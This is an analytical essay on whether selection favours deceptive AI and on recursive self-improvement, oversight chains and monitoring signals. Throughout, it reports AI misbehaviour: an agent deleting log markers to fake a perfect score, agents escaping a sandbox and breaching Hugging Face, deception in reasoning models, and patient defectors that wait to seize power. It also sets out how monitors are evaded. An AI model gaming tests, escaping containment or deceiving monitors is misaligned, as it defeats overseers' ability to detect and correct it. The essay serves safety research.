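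Deception can also lose a system its successors. If an undetected deceiver gets 10 percent more successors than an honest system, and a detected one gets none, deception stops being an advantage once developers catch more than about 9 percent of deceivers per generation (1 − 1/1.1). If they caught half, an undetected deceiver would need twice as many successors as an honest system for deception to break even. In practice, penalties are much milder. OpenAI's monitor flagged some deception in every reasoning model for which the company published a rate, and OpenAI released them all.

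### Would objective tests help?

Harris tentatively suggests limiting how much fitness a program can gain and basing fitness on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. Flattery can't raise a program's score on a test that only checks whether its code runs. He concedes that programs may still learn to exploit the test, but argues that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

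*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working system of this kind. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. Versions that can still edit code go into an archive. The system chooses later parents from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The underlying language model never changes. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

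However, in another of the system's tasks, one agent earned a perfect score by cheating. The test used markers in the logs to detect when an agent had made up tool use. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that the agent removed the markers instead of fixing the problem. OpenAI's agents similarly directed effort at the scoring system during the Hugging Face incident.

Harris's distinction between cheating a test and deceiving people is hard to apply to this case. The agent cheated an automatic test, but anybody who relied on those logs would also have believed that it no longer made things up. His proof also doesn't require the evaluator to be human. If f_D stands for whatever a program gains by exploiting an automatic test, the same theorem shows that selection maximises both capability and exploitation.

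Harris's remedy of using objective tests would remove the reward for charming an evaluator, but it would also remove the evaluator's chance to notice a problem and refuse to build on that system. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding depends on people rejecting animals whose behaviour they dislike. A coding test can't screen out agents for being secretive or favour those that write code people can inspect.

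Some developers hide the test instead. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the research agent AIDE² keeps a rewrite of its own code only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the test makes it harder for the agent to tailor a rewrite to it. But each decision to keep or reject a rewrite reveals a little about the test, so repeated selection could still favour rewrites that exploit it.

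Lo and Zhao examine what happens when a test is slightly wrong. In their example, the best behaviour changes and a population has to adapt. They measure the loss as the growth the population misses because its behaviour isn't the best. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of this loss, because the better-adapted line starts out very rare. This falls to 22 generations if individuals also learn and pass on what they learn, and to 6.2 if they also try out new variants of themselves and keep the best.

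Suppose growth is fastest when systems choose a certain action 60 percent of the time, but the test scores them highest when they choose it 55 percent of the time. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, the loss measured by the test halves in less than a generation. Selection on real results halves the true loss about once every 68 generations, and only if a line with the right behaviour has survived. More search makes the systems reach the wrong target faster but doesn't improve the test.

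### How fast could this happen?

Harris's theorems describe the distant future and give no dates. A population with only two types gives some idea of the pace. If the deceptive type gets a fraction s more successors per generation than the honest type, and both pass on their behaviour perfectly, then

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

A share of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 50 percent means even odds. Going from one to the other therefore takes ln 99 / ln(1 + s) generations:

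| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 50% | At 3 months each | At 1 year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 115 years | 462 years |
| 5% | 94 | 24 years | 94 years |
| 20% | 25 | 6 years | 25 years |
| 100% | 7 | 2 years | 7 years |

The times in years are based on Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which defines a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year. At that pace, a small advantage for deception would hardly matter over the few years when most of the danger occurs in Johnston's model. Developers could also cancel a 5 percent advantage by correcting about 5 percent of deceptive successors in each generation.

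A company that releases a new model might train several candidates, choose one and build everything afterwards on that one. It doesn't divide its computing power smoothly among thousands of types. Suppose 1 percent of candidates use a trick that always earns them the highest score. If the company picks the best of 10 candidates, it has about a 10 percent chance of picking one that cheats. With 100 candidates, the chance is 63 percent. In either case, the share of released models that cheat can go from zero to 100 percent in a single step. One good check before release could prevent this, but it wouldn't be enough if thousands of lines were spreading independently.

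Selection also happens within each cycle. Developers compare training data, graders and intermediate versions of a model long before release, and a self-editing agent can go through dozens of versions in one experiment. If these comparisons count as generations, 25 generations could take only weeks. They should count only if the trait passes from one version to the next, as a trick in an agent's code does, unlike one that appeared in a discarded experiment.

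### What Harris leaves out

In Harris's tree, traits pass only from a program to its own descendants. Programs don't communicate, form alliances or compete strategically. Developers can't merge two codebases or reuse part of an older system. Real AI development includes plenty of such interaction and reuse, which could make deception spread much faster than in the table, as the fake proofs did among the Gemini agents.

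His programs also can't change how they design successors in response to what people do, and people can't change their criteria after they discover a deception. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* adds some human responses. Lo and Zhao show that selection can favour helpful behaviour even when helping uses some of a system's resources. Systems that share software can all fail together, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. If such a failure happens in 2 percent of generations and helping uses 10 percent of a system's resources, selection favours helping up to 20 percent of the time. This assumes the best case, in which people recognise helpful systems perfectly and the systems can't restore themselves. Once the systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection no longer favours helping.

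Lo and Zhao also consider people who punish unhelpful systems by restricting their reproduction. Honest compliance costs a system 10 percent of its growth in their example, pretending to comply costs 15 percent, and escaping human control costs 20 percent. The evaluators judge both compliant and openly unhelpful systems wrongly 10 percent of the time, but a system that pays the cost of pretending or escaping avoids punishment altogether. The fastest-growing type depends on the penalty:

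| Reduction in growth for systems judged unhelpful | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|
| 10% | Openly unhelpful |
| 30% | Honestly compliant |
| 90% | Pretending to comply |

Selection favours honest compliance only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Smaller penalties are too weak to matter, and with larger ones honest systems lose so much to mistaken punishment that they would do better by pretending. The values for the burdens of complying and pretending are invented, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. By their formula, halving the error rate to 5 percent would remove the upper limit, so any penalty above about 11 percent would favour honesty. However, no penalty would favour honesty if pretending were less of a burden than complying.

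## Does faster progress make cooperation harder to keep?

Lo and Zhao put one generation of AI systems at three months to a year, so a small advantage for deception would take years to spread. If AI systems speed up the work of building AI, generations could become much shorter, which could leave people less time to find and correct faults. Whether this makes cooperation harder to keep depends on what speeds up. The same development could take less calendar time, each improvement could help produce the next, or developers could make a bigger jump in ability from one model to the next. Each of these can happen without the others.

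### A clock that runs on growth

In Johnston's two-pool model, the speed of AI progress makes no difference to where the uncooperative share ends up. To see why, let Λ (lambda) stand for everything that sets the pace of development, such as money, chips and better algorithms. As before, A is AI labour, F is total new production and F_u is its uncooperative part. Leaving aside the retirement of old systems, calendar time gives:

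growth of uncooperative labour = Λ × A × F_u

growth of all AI labour = Λ × A × F

AI labour therefore grows at a proportional rate of Λ × F, which is also the speed of the model's clock. The uncooperative share changes at a rate of Λ × (F_u − q_u × F). Dividing this by the speed of the clock gives the change per unit of growth:

q_u′ = Λ × (F_u − q_u × F) / (Λ × F) = F_u / F − q_u

Doubling Λ makes AI labour grow twice as fast and the uncooperative share change twice as fast, so the share is the same when AI labour reaches any given size. On Johnston's central path, the share passes 10 percent when AI labour is ten times human labour. This happens about 17 months after AI labour matches human labour if AI labour doubles every five months, and about 8 months after if it doubles every two and a half months.

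EleutherAI states that this result assumes the same factor multiplies everything, including human work. The pace can change over time and even depend on the shares. In the equations, doubling Λ also doubles the monitoring that a fixed number of people do in a month. Better tools might provide some of that increase, but more chips alone won't make people read twice as fast.

The result doesn't hold if something takes a fixed amount of calendar time, such as legislation, human review or some experiments. Suppose a new safety rule takes a year to write. If AI labour doubles every five months, it grows about fivefold in that time. If it doubles every two and a half months, it grows 28-fold, and the rule may apply to a kind of development that no longer exists.

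Some calendar-paced processes do less harm than others. If companies replaced old systems on a fixed schedule, this would change how quickly the share approached its long-run level but not the level itself. The fix rate, which is the doubling time of AI labour divided by the half-life of known faults, matters far more. Johnston holds it constant, so in his model developers fix faults faster whenever AI labour grows faster. Suppose instead that the half-life stays just under four months at any pace, perhaps because every fix needs human approval. With everything else at its central value and human labour negligible, his equations then give:

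| AI labour doubles every | Fix rate | Uncooperative share settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.5 | 15% |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 19% |
| 5 months | 1.3 | 25% |
| 4 months | 1.0 | 32% |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 100% |

The last row exaggerates the danger, because the share would take an extremely long time to get much past one half, and the equations are unreliable at that level. But three months is within Johnston's range for the doubling time, and the rows above it show that speed matters a lot if repair can't keep up. We can't tell which assumption is right from one half-life measured at one pace of growth. A company could test this by checking whether it fixes faults sooner in periods when its AI labour grows faster.

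Some proposals try to make oversight depend less on how fast people can work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests training a component on the past decisions of the person responsible for an AI agent. The component could refuse or narrow the agent's actions at machine speed, but only the person could approve them. If the person always approved a certain kind of action, the component could propose a standing permission for the person to approve once. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly proposes that people spend their effort on the few decisions rather than the many code changes.

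Neither proposal is evidence that this would work. Past decisions are least useful for unfamiliar actions, where Johnston expects leakage to be worst. The component would also be one more AI system to oversee, as *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges.

### When improvements produce more improvements

Progress could also become self-amplifying. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) works out when an improvement in AI's research ability leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going. His model covers only capability, so a laboratory could pass his threshold whether its AI systems all support oversight or all undermine it.

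The threshold depends on a reproduction number, like the one that tells epidemiologists whether an outbreak will grow:

R = χ × a / σ

- a, the recursive gain, is how much better AI research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration, training and release.
- σ (sigma), the frontier hardening, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.

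Suppose a 1 percent improvement could raise later productivity by 3 percent, but only half of that gain survives (χ = 0.5), and the next improvement becomes 2 percent harder to find. Then R is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75, so the effect fades from one cycle to the next. If the company then automates its testing and this raises χ to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the effect grows, even though no model has become more capable.

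In the basic version of the model, more money or more chips speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that R is above 1, and a process whose R has just risen above 1 may look like ordinary growth for some time.

An improvement can only help with research once it is part of a working successor. If this takes τ years, the growth rate λ of a small gain satisfies

λ + v × σ = v × σ × R × e^(−λτ)

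where v is the pace of development. As v becomes very large, the λ at the start stops mattering, and what remains is 1 = R × e^(−λτ), or

λ = ln R / τ

A gain can't grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, however much a company spends. If R is 1.5, it can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with six-month cycles, or about fivefold with three-month cycles.

Given this limit, the effect of slow human review depends on whether development waits for it. Review that takes a fixed number of weeks falls behind if development continues without it. But if every successor has to wait for the review, the review becomes part of the cycle and caps the amplification.

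Burtsev illustrates the model with several values of a. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit of the current research approach and superintelligence at 80 percent. He also sets the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. The peak values of R below follow from his formula:

| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
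|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When a is 3, R barely exceeds 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in about half the time. R eventually falls in every row because improvements become harder to find near the limit, though a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another episode. No one has measured a, χ or the hardening, and Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts.

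His result for groups of laboratories is more worrying for anyone who monitors companies one at a time. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.8, and each gain in one also produces 0.3 of a gain in the other, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. A gain of 1 in the first laboratory then leads to 0.8 there and 0.3 in the second, for a total of 1.1, which grows to 1.21 in the next cycle. The pair is therefore self-amplifying even though neither laboratory is on its own. With more laboratories and unequal links, the group's R is the largest eigenvalue of the table of gains within and between them.

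In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that are each below the threshold share their advances freely. They take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while more secretive laboratories that put in 25 percent more effort take 6.1. An outside study of a single company, like METR's of Anthropic, could therefore correctly find no self-amplification while the industry as a whole was already past the threshold.

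### Are today's loops strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a closely related threshold and try to put numbers into it. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It would if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

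They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms more efficient by a factor of e (about 2.72) raises this score by about 6.5 points. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

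Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold benefit, which is probably too high. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that present loops are not yet self-sustaining but seem to be getting stronger.

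The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests, because the 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent return would be 19 percent per point, above the 15 percent threshold.

The threshold could also be too high or too low. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold per year for all stages together, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the rough estimate of 9 percent. But OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

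This paper is also about capability. Its only point about misaligned AI is a brief argument that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place. But one of its distinctions matters a great deal for cooperation. AI systems might improve quickly only at "narrow" work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at work that calls for judgement.

Much oversight calls for judgement, so AI systems could become much better at building AI but only a little better at monitoring it. A single pace factor would then no longer multiply everything in Johnston's equations, so speed would no longer cancel out. With his central values, a drop of about a quarter in monitoring's effectiveness relative to growth would leave takeover as the only outcome. Researchers could look for this by comparing how much each new model speeds up training code with how much it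 improves the detection of planted faults.

### Bigger steps between generations

Developers hope to use trusted models to check more capable ones. Each model that passes can then check the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often every check in the chain would succeed.

They treat each check as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. The players have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

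p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A player's rating in a game depends on its general ability, for which the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They tested up to 14 models in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge (the Guard) picks one.
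- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events.

General ability helped Guards more than Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. Even there, more capable Houdinis did better only because they produced working flaws more often, and those flaws were no harder to spot.

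The researchers used these results to calculate how likely oversight would be to succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard, using the best number of steps. The success rates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The rates generally fell further for still stronger systems.

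Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the probabilities, rather than having a whole chain of models play these games. The strongest and weakest models they used were only 274 points apart, so they got the 400-point results by extending the trend lines. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and they schemed because the researchers told them to. We can therefore learn little about current systems from these percentages, though the reasoning about chains still applies.

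### How many steps are best?

All the steps have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Ten steps that are each 95 percent reliable all succeed 60 percent of the time. Each step would have to be 99 percent reliable for all ten to succeed 90 percent of the time.

This seems to favour a few large steps, but smaller steps are also easier to oversee. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that ability helps both sides equally. The table uses the researchers' formula with two invented cases. In one, the game favours the Guard by 600 points when both players are equally able, and in the other it favours neither:

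| Number of steps | Size of each step | Success if the game favours the Guard | Success if it favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 80 | 61% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 40 | 46% | under 0.1% |

When the game favours the Guard, splitting one huge step into four nearly triples the chance of success. Beyond four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. When the game favours neither side, every additional step lowers the chance of success. Taking smaller steps therefore can't replace a method of oversight that gives the overseer a real advantage.

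In the tested games, the best number of steps rose with the ability gap for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best for very capable systems.

Multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent. If one blind spot caused every failure, all ten steps could succeed 95 percent of the time. If each step failed on different occasions, the figure could be as low as 50 percent. One failure also ends the chain, whereas in Johnston's model developers may still correct a fault they missed in an earlier generation.

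Long chains of steps can succeed if errors stay rare enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a puzzle in which the error rate per step barely changed as the puzzle grew. But successive AI systems probably get harder to check as they improve, unlike the moves in a puzzle.

Later research has not settled how real chains behave. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way for weaker overseers to restrain a stronger agent while it works, which covers one link of a chain. An October 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, still lists whether oversight stays effective after AI systems revise the process that improves them as a question for future work.

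Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk depends on how often developers build a new generation. If each generation carries a 5 percent chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of having kept control falls to 50 percent after 13.5 generations. That takes nearly seven years with a new generation every six months, and about three and a half years with one every three months.

However, more frequent generations can also mean smaller steps for the same progress. In the example that favours the Guard, a single step of 400 points fails 24 percent of the time, while the chance that at least one of two 200-point steps fails is 17 percent. A company that speeds up by releasing twice as many models, each with the usual gain, may therefore take less risk than one that keeps its six-month schedule and doubles the gain per model. With today's five-month doubling time, AI labour grows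 about 2.3-fold in six months. If the doubling time were half as long, it would grow fivefold over the same period.

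## Which observations would indicate a safe trajectory?

Nobody can observe the uncooperative share directly, only the rate of misbehaviour that monitors and audits catch. The simplest warning signal relies only on whether this rate is above or below today's level (about 2.5 percent) when AI labour reaches parity with human labour.

EleutherAI tested this rule on 900 sampled worlds. In 35 percent of them, the uncooperative share stays below 10 percent permanently. If the reading is taken at parity between AI and human labour, this figure is 60 percent among worlds with a reading at or below today's level and 29 percent among worlds with a higher reading. If the reading is taken later, when AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79 and 22 percent.

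### How much a reassuring reading is worth

These percentages give the chance of a good outcome after each reading. They don't directly show how often a good world produces a reassuring reading, but we can work that out. If p is the fraction of all worlds with a reassuring reading at parity, then

0.35 = 0.60 × p + 0.29 × (1 − p)

and p is 0.06 / 0.31, or about 0.19. For 1,000 worlds, this means:

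| Reading at parity | Good worlds | Bad worlds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below today's level | 116 | 77 | 193 |
| Above today's level | 234 | 573 | 807 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Only a third of the good worlds (116 of 350) give the reassuring reading, so we should expect a worrying one even if things are going well. A worrying reading is only 1.3 times as likely in a bad world as in a good one. A reassuring reading is more informative, because it is 2.8 times as likely in a good world as in a bad one. At five times parity, about half of the good worlds and 7 percent of the bad ones give a reassuring reading, a ratio of seven.

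People who disagree with Johnston's 35 percent can apply the same ratios to their own estimates. After a reassuring reading at parity, someone who began at 70 percent should move to about 87, and someone who began at 10 percent should move to about 24.

So many good worlds look bad partly because of how Johnston drew his samples. Every world starts with an uncooperative share of 5 percent and an observability between 30 and 90 percent. The observed rate therefore starts between 1.5 and 4.5 percent, and in about two thirds of the draws (before he discards some) it starts above 2.5 percent. In a world whose monitors catch 80 percent of misbehaviour, the observed rate starts at 4 percent. If it falls to 3 percent by parity, the rule still raises an alarm, although monitoring is excellent and behaviour has probably improved. Comparing each world with its own starting rate would avoid this problem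 and would probably separate good worlds from bad ones better.

The later reading is much more reliable, but it comes about a year after parity if AI labour doubles every five months. By then, more than a quarter of the worlds that end above 20 percent have already passed that level. Observers also have to agree on when parity arrives, which is hard when estimates of AI's contribution vary widely.

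### Why a clean record is not enough

For every good path in his sample, Johnston found a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. This is possible because very different shares can produce the same observed rate. His equations with central values, negligible human labour and enough time for observability to settle give:

| True uncooperative share | Observability | Observed rate |
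|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 2% |
| 10% | 43% | 4% |
| 25% | 34% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 75% | 9% | 7% |
| 93% | 2% | 2% |

An observed rate of 2 percent could therefore mean a small problem or an almost complete takeover. Johnston distrusts his equations in the range covered by the lower rows, but the same ambiguity can arise at small shares. If the true share doubles from 5 to 10 percent while observability halves from 50 to 25 percent, the observed rate stays at 2.5 percent.

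But the finding about matching paths is less alarming than it sounds, because two percentage points is a loose match when the rate itself is about 2.5 percent. Johnston's line between good and bad is also arbitrary. Paths that settle at 9 and 11 percent count as good and bad respectively, and nobody should expect to tell them apart. By parity, a third of his sampled paths are already more than a percentage point from every good path.

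Evidence of problems is easier to trust than evidence of safety. If monitors flag 20 percent of the work and at least half of the flags are correct, then at least 10 percent of the work has problems, however much the monitors miss.

Johnston also predicts that the observed rate of misbehaviour will bend upward as people do less of the work, unless developers put more effort into safety. If inheritance causes this, researchers should find more cases of misbehaviour passing between models, sessions or the software that models work in. A rise without such cases would more likely come from harder tasks or more sensitive monitors.

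### Testing old models with new tools

Retrospective audits can help separate a change in behaviour from a change in detection. An old model no longer changes, so if a newer audit finds more misbehaviour in it on the same tasks, the difference must come from the audit. Johnston writes the fraction that an audit from time t′ detects in a model from time t as

O(t, t′) = m(t′) / (m(t′) + e(t))

where m is the audit's coverage and e is the evasion that the model's work presents, whether deliberate or not. As m grows and e stays fixed, detection approaches 100 percent and the observed rate approaches the true one.

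The following example uses invented numbers. A company releases one model a year and tests every model it has kept with each new audit. Coverage doubles every year, but evasion triples from one model to the next. The true misbehaviour rates of models A to D are 5, 6, 8 and 11 percent. The audits find:

| | 2026 audit | 2027 audit | 2028 audit | 2029 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (2026) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
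| Model B (2027) | | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Model C (2028) | | | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Model D (2029) | | | | 2.5% |

If a company published only the result at each release, its record would look stable at 2.5, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.5 percent while the true rate more than doubled. The 2029 column is even more misleading, because it seems to show that D behaves much better than A when D is only harder for that audit to catch. Johnston's estimate of the fix rate comes from columns of this kind, so it could count misbehavior as fixed when the audit has only failed to catch it.

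Model A's results rise by smaller and smaller steps, and since coverage doubles each year, we can estimate where they will level off. The reciprocals of the first three results are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. The gap between them halves each time, so they are approaching 0.20, which corresponds to a true rate of 5 percent. The audit at release therefore caught only half of A's misbehaviour. The same calculation gives 6 percent for B, but the company can't do it until B's third audit, in 2029. It would then know that misbehaviour rose from 5 to 6 percent between A and B, while the model it was using by that time misbehaved in 11 percent of its work.

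If a row keeps rising, audits at the time of release were missing a lot. If it levels off, auditors may have found nearly everything, or auditing may have stopped improving. Johnston therefore wants to see results level off on old models while auditors keep finding new kinds of misbehaviour in new ones. That test would be ambiguous if new models had no new faults to find. Planted faults could help, since a better audit should find more of them whether or not natural misbehaviour has declined. A capable system could also try to control which faults auditors discover so that both signs looked healthy, but Johnston thinks this would require a large advantage over the auditors.

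### What re-scoring has found so far

The available evidence comes from the older models that Anthropic re-scored with newer versions of Petri. Their scores tended to rise, as Johnston's model predicts. He found no sign of the scores leveling off, but they had had little time to do so, because the oldest models in his comparison were from the Claude 4.5 series.

This supports the prediction only weakly. Both the audit and the AI judge changed with every card, and a stricter judge would raise the scores without finding anything new. Johnston also had AI systems read the scores off bar charts, to within 0.1 or 0.2 points.

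False alarms could produce the same pattern in audits that count cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks involve misbehaviour. An old audit flags 25 of them and nothing else, so it reports 2.5 percent. A new audit flags 30 of them, but also 19 (2 percent) of the 950 harmless tasks, so it reports 4.9 percent. The reported rate nearly doubles, although the share of misbehaviour detected rises only from 50 to 60 percent. Only the case-by-case comparison that Johnston suggests would reveal that false alarms caused most of the increase.

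OpenAI has tried something similar on a real incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company ran its newer monitors on the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. However, OpenAI built these monitors after the incident, when it knew what such an attack looked like, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch misbehaviour nobody has recognised yet.

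Companies can do such tests only if they keep the necessary material. EleutherAI recommends preserving three things:

- Model weights, because saved transcripts show only what a model did at the time, not how it would respond to a new test.
- Old audit tools, including the judge models, so that new models can take the same tests as their predecessors.
- The development context, meaning the tasks, software and instructions the model worked with, which affect how it behaves.

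The context is the hardest part to preserve, because agents often search the web and nobody can save all of it. The sample of tasks should also represent the work the old model did. If each new version of an audit adds situations that the model never encountered in that work, the score could keep rising even after auditors had found all the misbehaviour that mattered. An archive also lets auditors check, with hindsight, whether a particular fault influenced later models.

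### The hump after a sudden failure

A sudden failure should be easier to notice than a slow one. When uncooperative systems suddenly start doing much of the work, they need time to develop ways of evading monitors. Until then, existing monitors still catch much of what they do, so the observed rate of uncooperative behavior rises. It falls again as the systems find more ways to evade monitoring.

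Suppose the share is already 25 percent when leakage from cooperative AI jumps to 0.9, the value Johnston used for the AI 2027 scenario. With his other central values and negligible human labour, the equations give approximately:

| Doublings of AI labour since the jump | True share | Observability | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 34% | 8% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 86% | 15% | 13% |
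| 3 | 93% | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 5% | 5% |

The observed rate of misbehaviour more than doubles, then returns to its old level while the true share keeps rising. With a five-month doubling time, this rise and fall takes a little over a year. A company that launched a safety campaign at the peak would see the observed rate fall by more than half over the next ten months, and would probably credit the campaign. Later audits of the models from those months could show that the decline came from worse detection.

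A gradual failure may leave no such hump. EleutherAI compares the jump with a world in which leakage has been about 0.47 all along. In that world, nearly 40 percent of AI work is already uncooperative, but monitors catch only about 7 percent of it, which is consistent with today's observed rate. Both worlds reach near-total takeover when AI labour is a hundred times human labour, but with constant leakage the observed rate gives no obvious warning. Johnston includes the constant-leakage world as an illustration, since he considers observability below 30 percent implausible.

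Even a sudden failure would leave no hump in the observed rate if the same change made models harder to monitor. In the equations, evasion builds up only gradually, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became much harder to monitor in a single release. If a new model raised the uncooperative share from 5 to 25 percent and cut observability from 50 to 10 percent, the observed rate would stay at 2.5 percent.

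Johnston expects detection to be weakest in the newest models and the newest kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports one example that fits this expectation, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Companies should therefore be most careful about reassuring results in work where AI has only just become useful.

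### Green, orange and red

Johnston hopes that such measurements could eventually support an early-warning system with three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk of takeover is low, measurements are reliable and there is room for error.
- In the orange zone, the risk is still low and measurements still work, but development has drifted and developers need to bring it back.
- In the red zone, either the risk is too high or the measurements are failing.

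The system has to give a warning before development reaches the red zone, but it doesn't have to work reliably after that. This makes the task easier, because in the green and orange zones cooperative systems still far outnumber the ones trying to deceive them. However, people would need separate evidence that development started in the green zone. That evidence would be hard to get while the data on today's misbehaviour are compatible with almost any share of deceptive systems.

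Johnston doesn't say where the borders should be, but they depend on how quickly people can respond. At parity, a share of 5 percent rises in his equations by about 2.2 points per unit of growth, or 0.3 points a month at a five-month doubling time. If detecting and correcting a problem takes six months, the share rises by about 1.8 points, so the orange zone would have to start at about 8 percent to keep the share below 10. With a delay of 18 months, it would have to start at 4.5 percent, which is below Johnston's estimate for today. Retrospective audits that take two years are therefore too slow to be the only warning. Johnston suggests using older, better-understood models for AI development, because auditors will have had more time to study them.

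### Systems that wait

The most serious objection concerns what Johnston calls patient defectors, AI systems that behave well almost all the time but watch for a rare chance to gain a lot of power with little risk of detection.

He replies that looking out for such an opportunity is itself uncooperative, so a world with many patient defectors is not in the green zone. This excludes them by definition but doesn't help anyone find them. Suppose an opportunity worth taking comes up in one task in 10,000. A representative archive of 5,000 tasks has about a 60 percent chance of containing none, in which case even a complete record of the model's actions would show nothing wrong. Auditors would have to create tempting situations, which the model might recognise as tests, or examine its internal workings for signs that it is waiting.

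Johnston also argues that a few defectors could not easily block the research that would expose them. If they can sabotage only one study in 50, other studies will probably make the same discovery. This is plausible for research that many teams pursue independently, but less so for a monitoring tool that one company builds once and everyone relies on.

Defectors that spread on purpose would also face much larger teams of cooperative systems looking for the same methods, and Johnston expects those teams to find the methods first. But the defenders have to find every method that works, because the defectors need only one. If patient defection instead became more common as a side effect of training, he expects auditors would take longer and longer to finish finding faults in old models. The time audits take is therefore a useful sign to look for, provided they can eventually find this kind of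 behaviour. Johnston presents these replies as plausible rather than conclusive.

### The evidence in a safety case

OpenAI has proposed a different way to decide whether to go ahead, based on an argument about each training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

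OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

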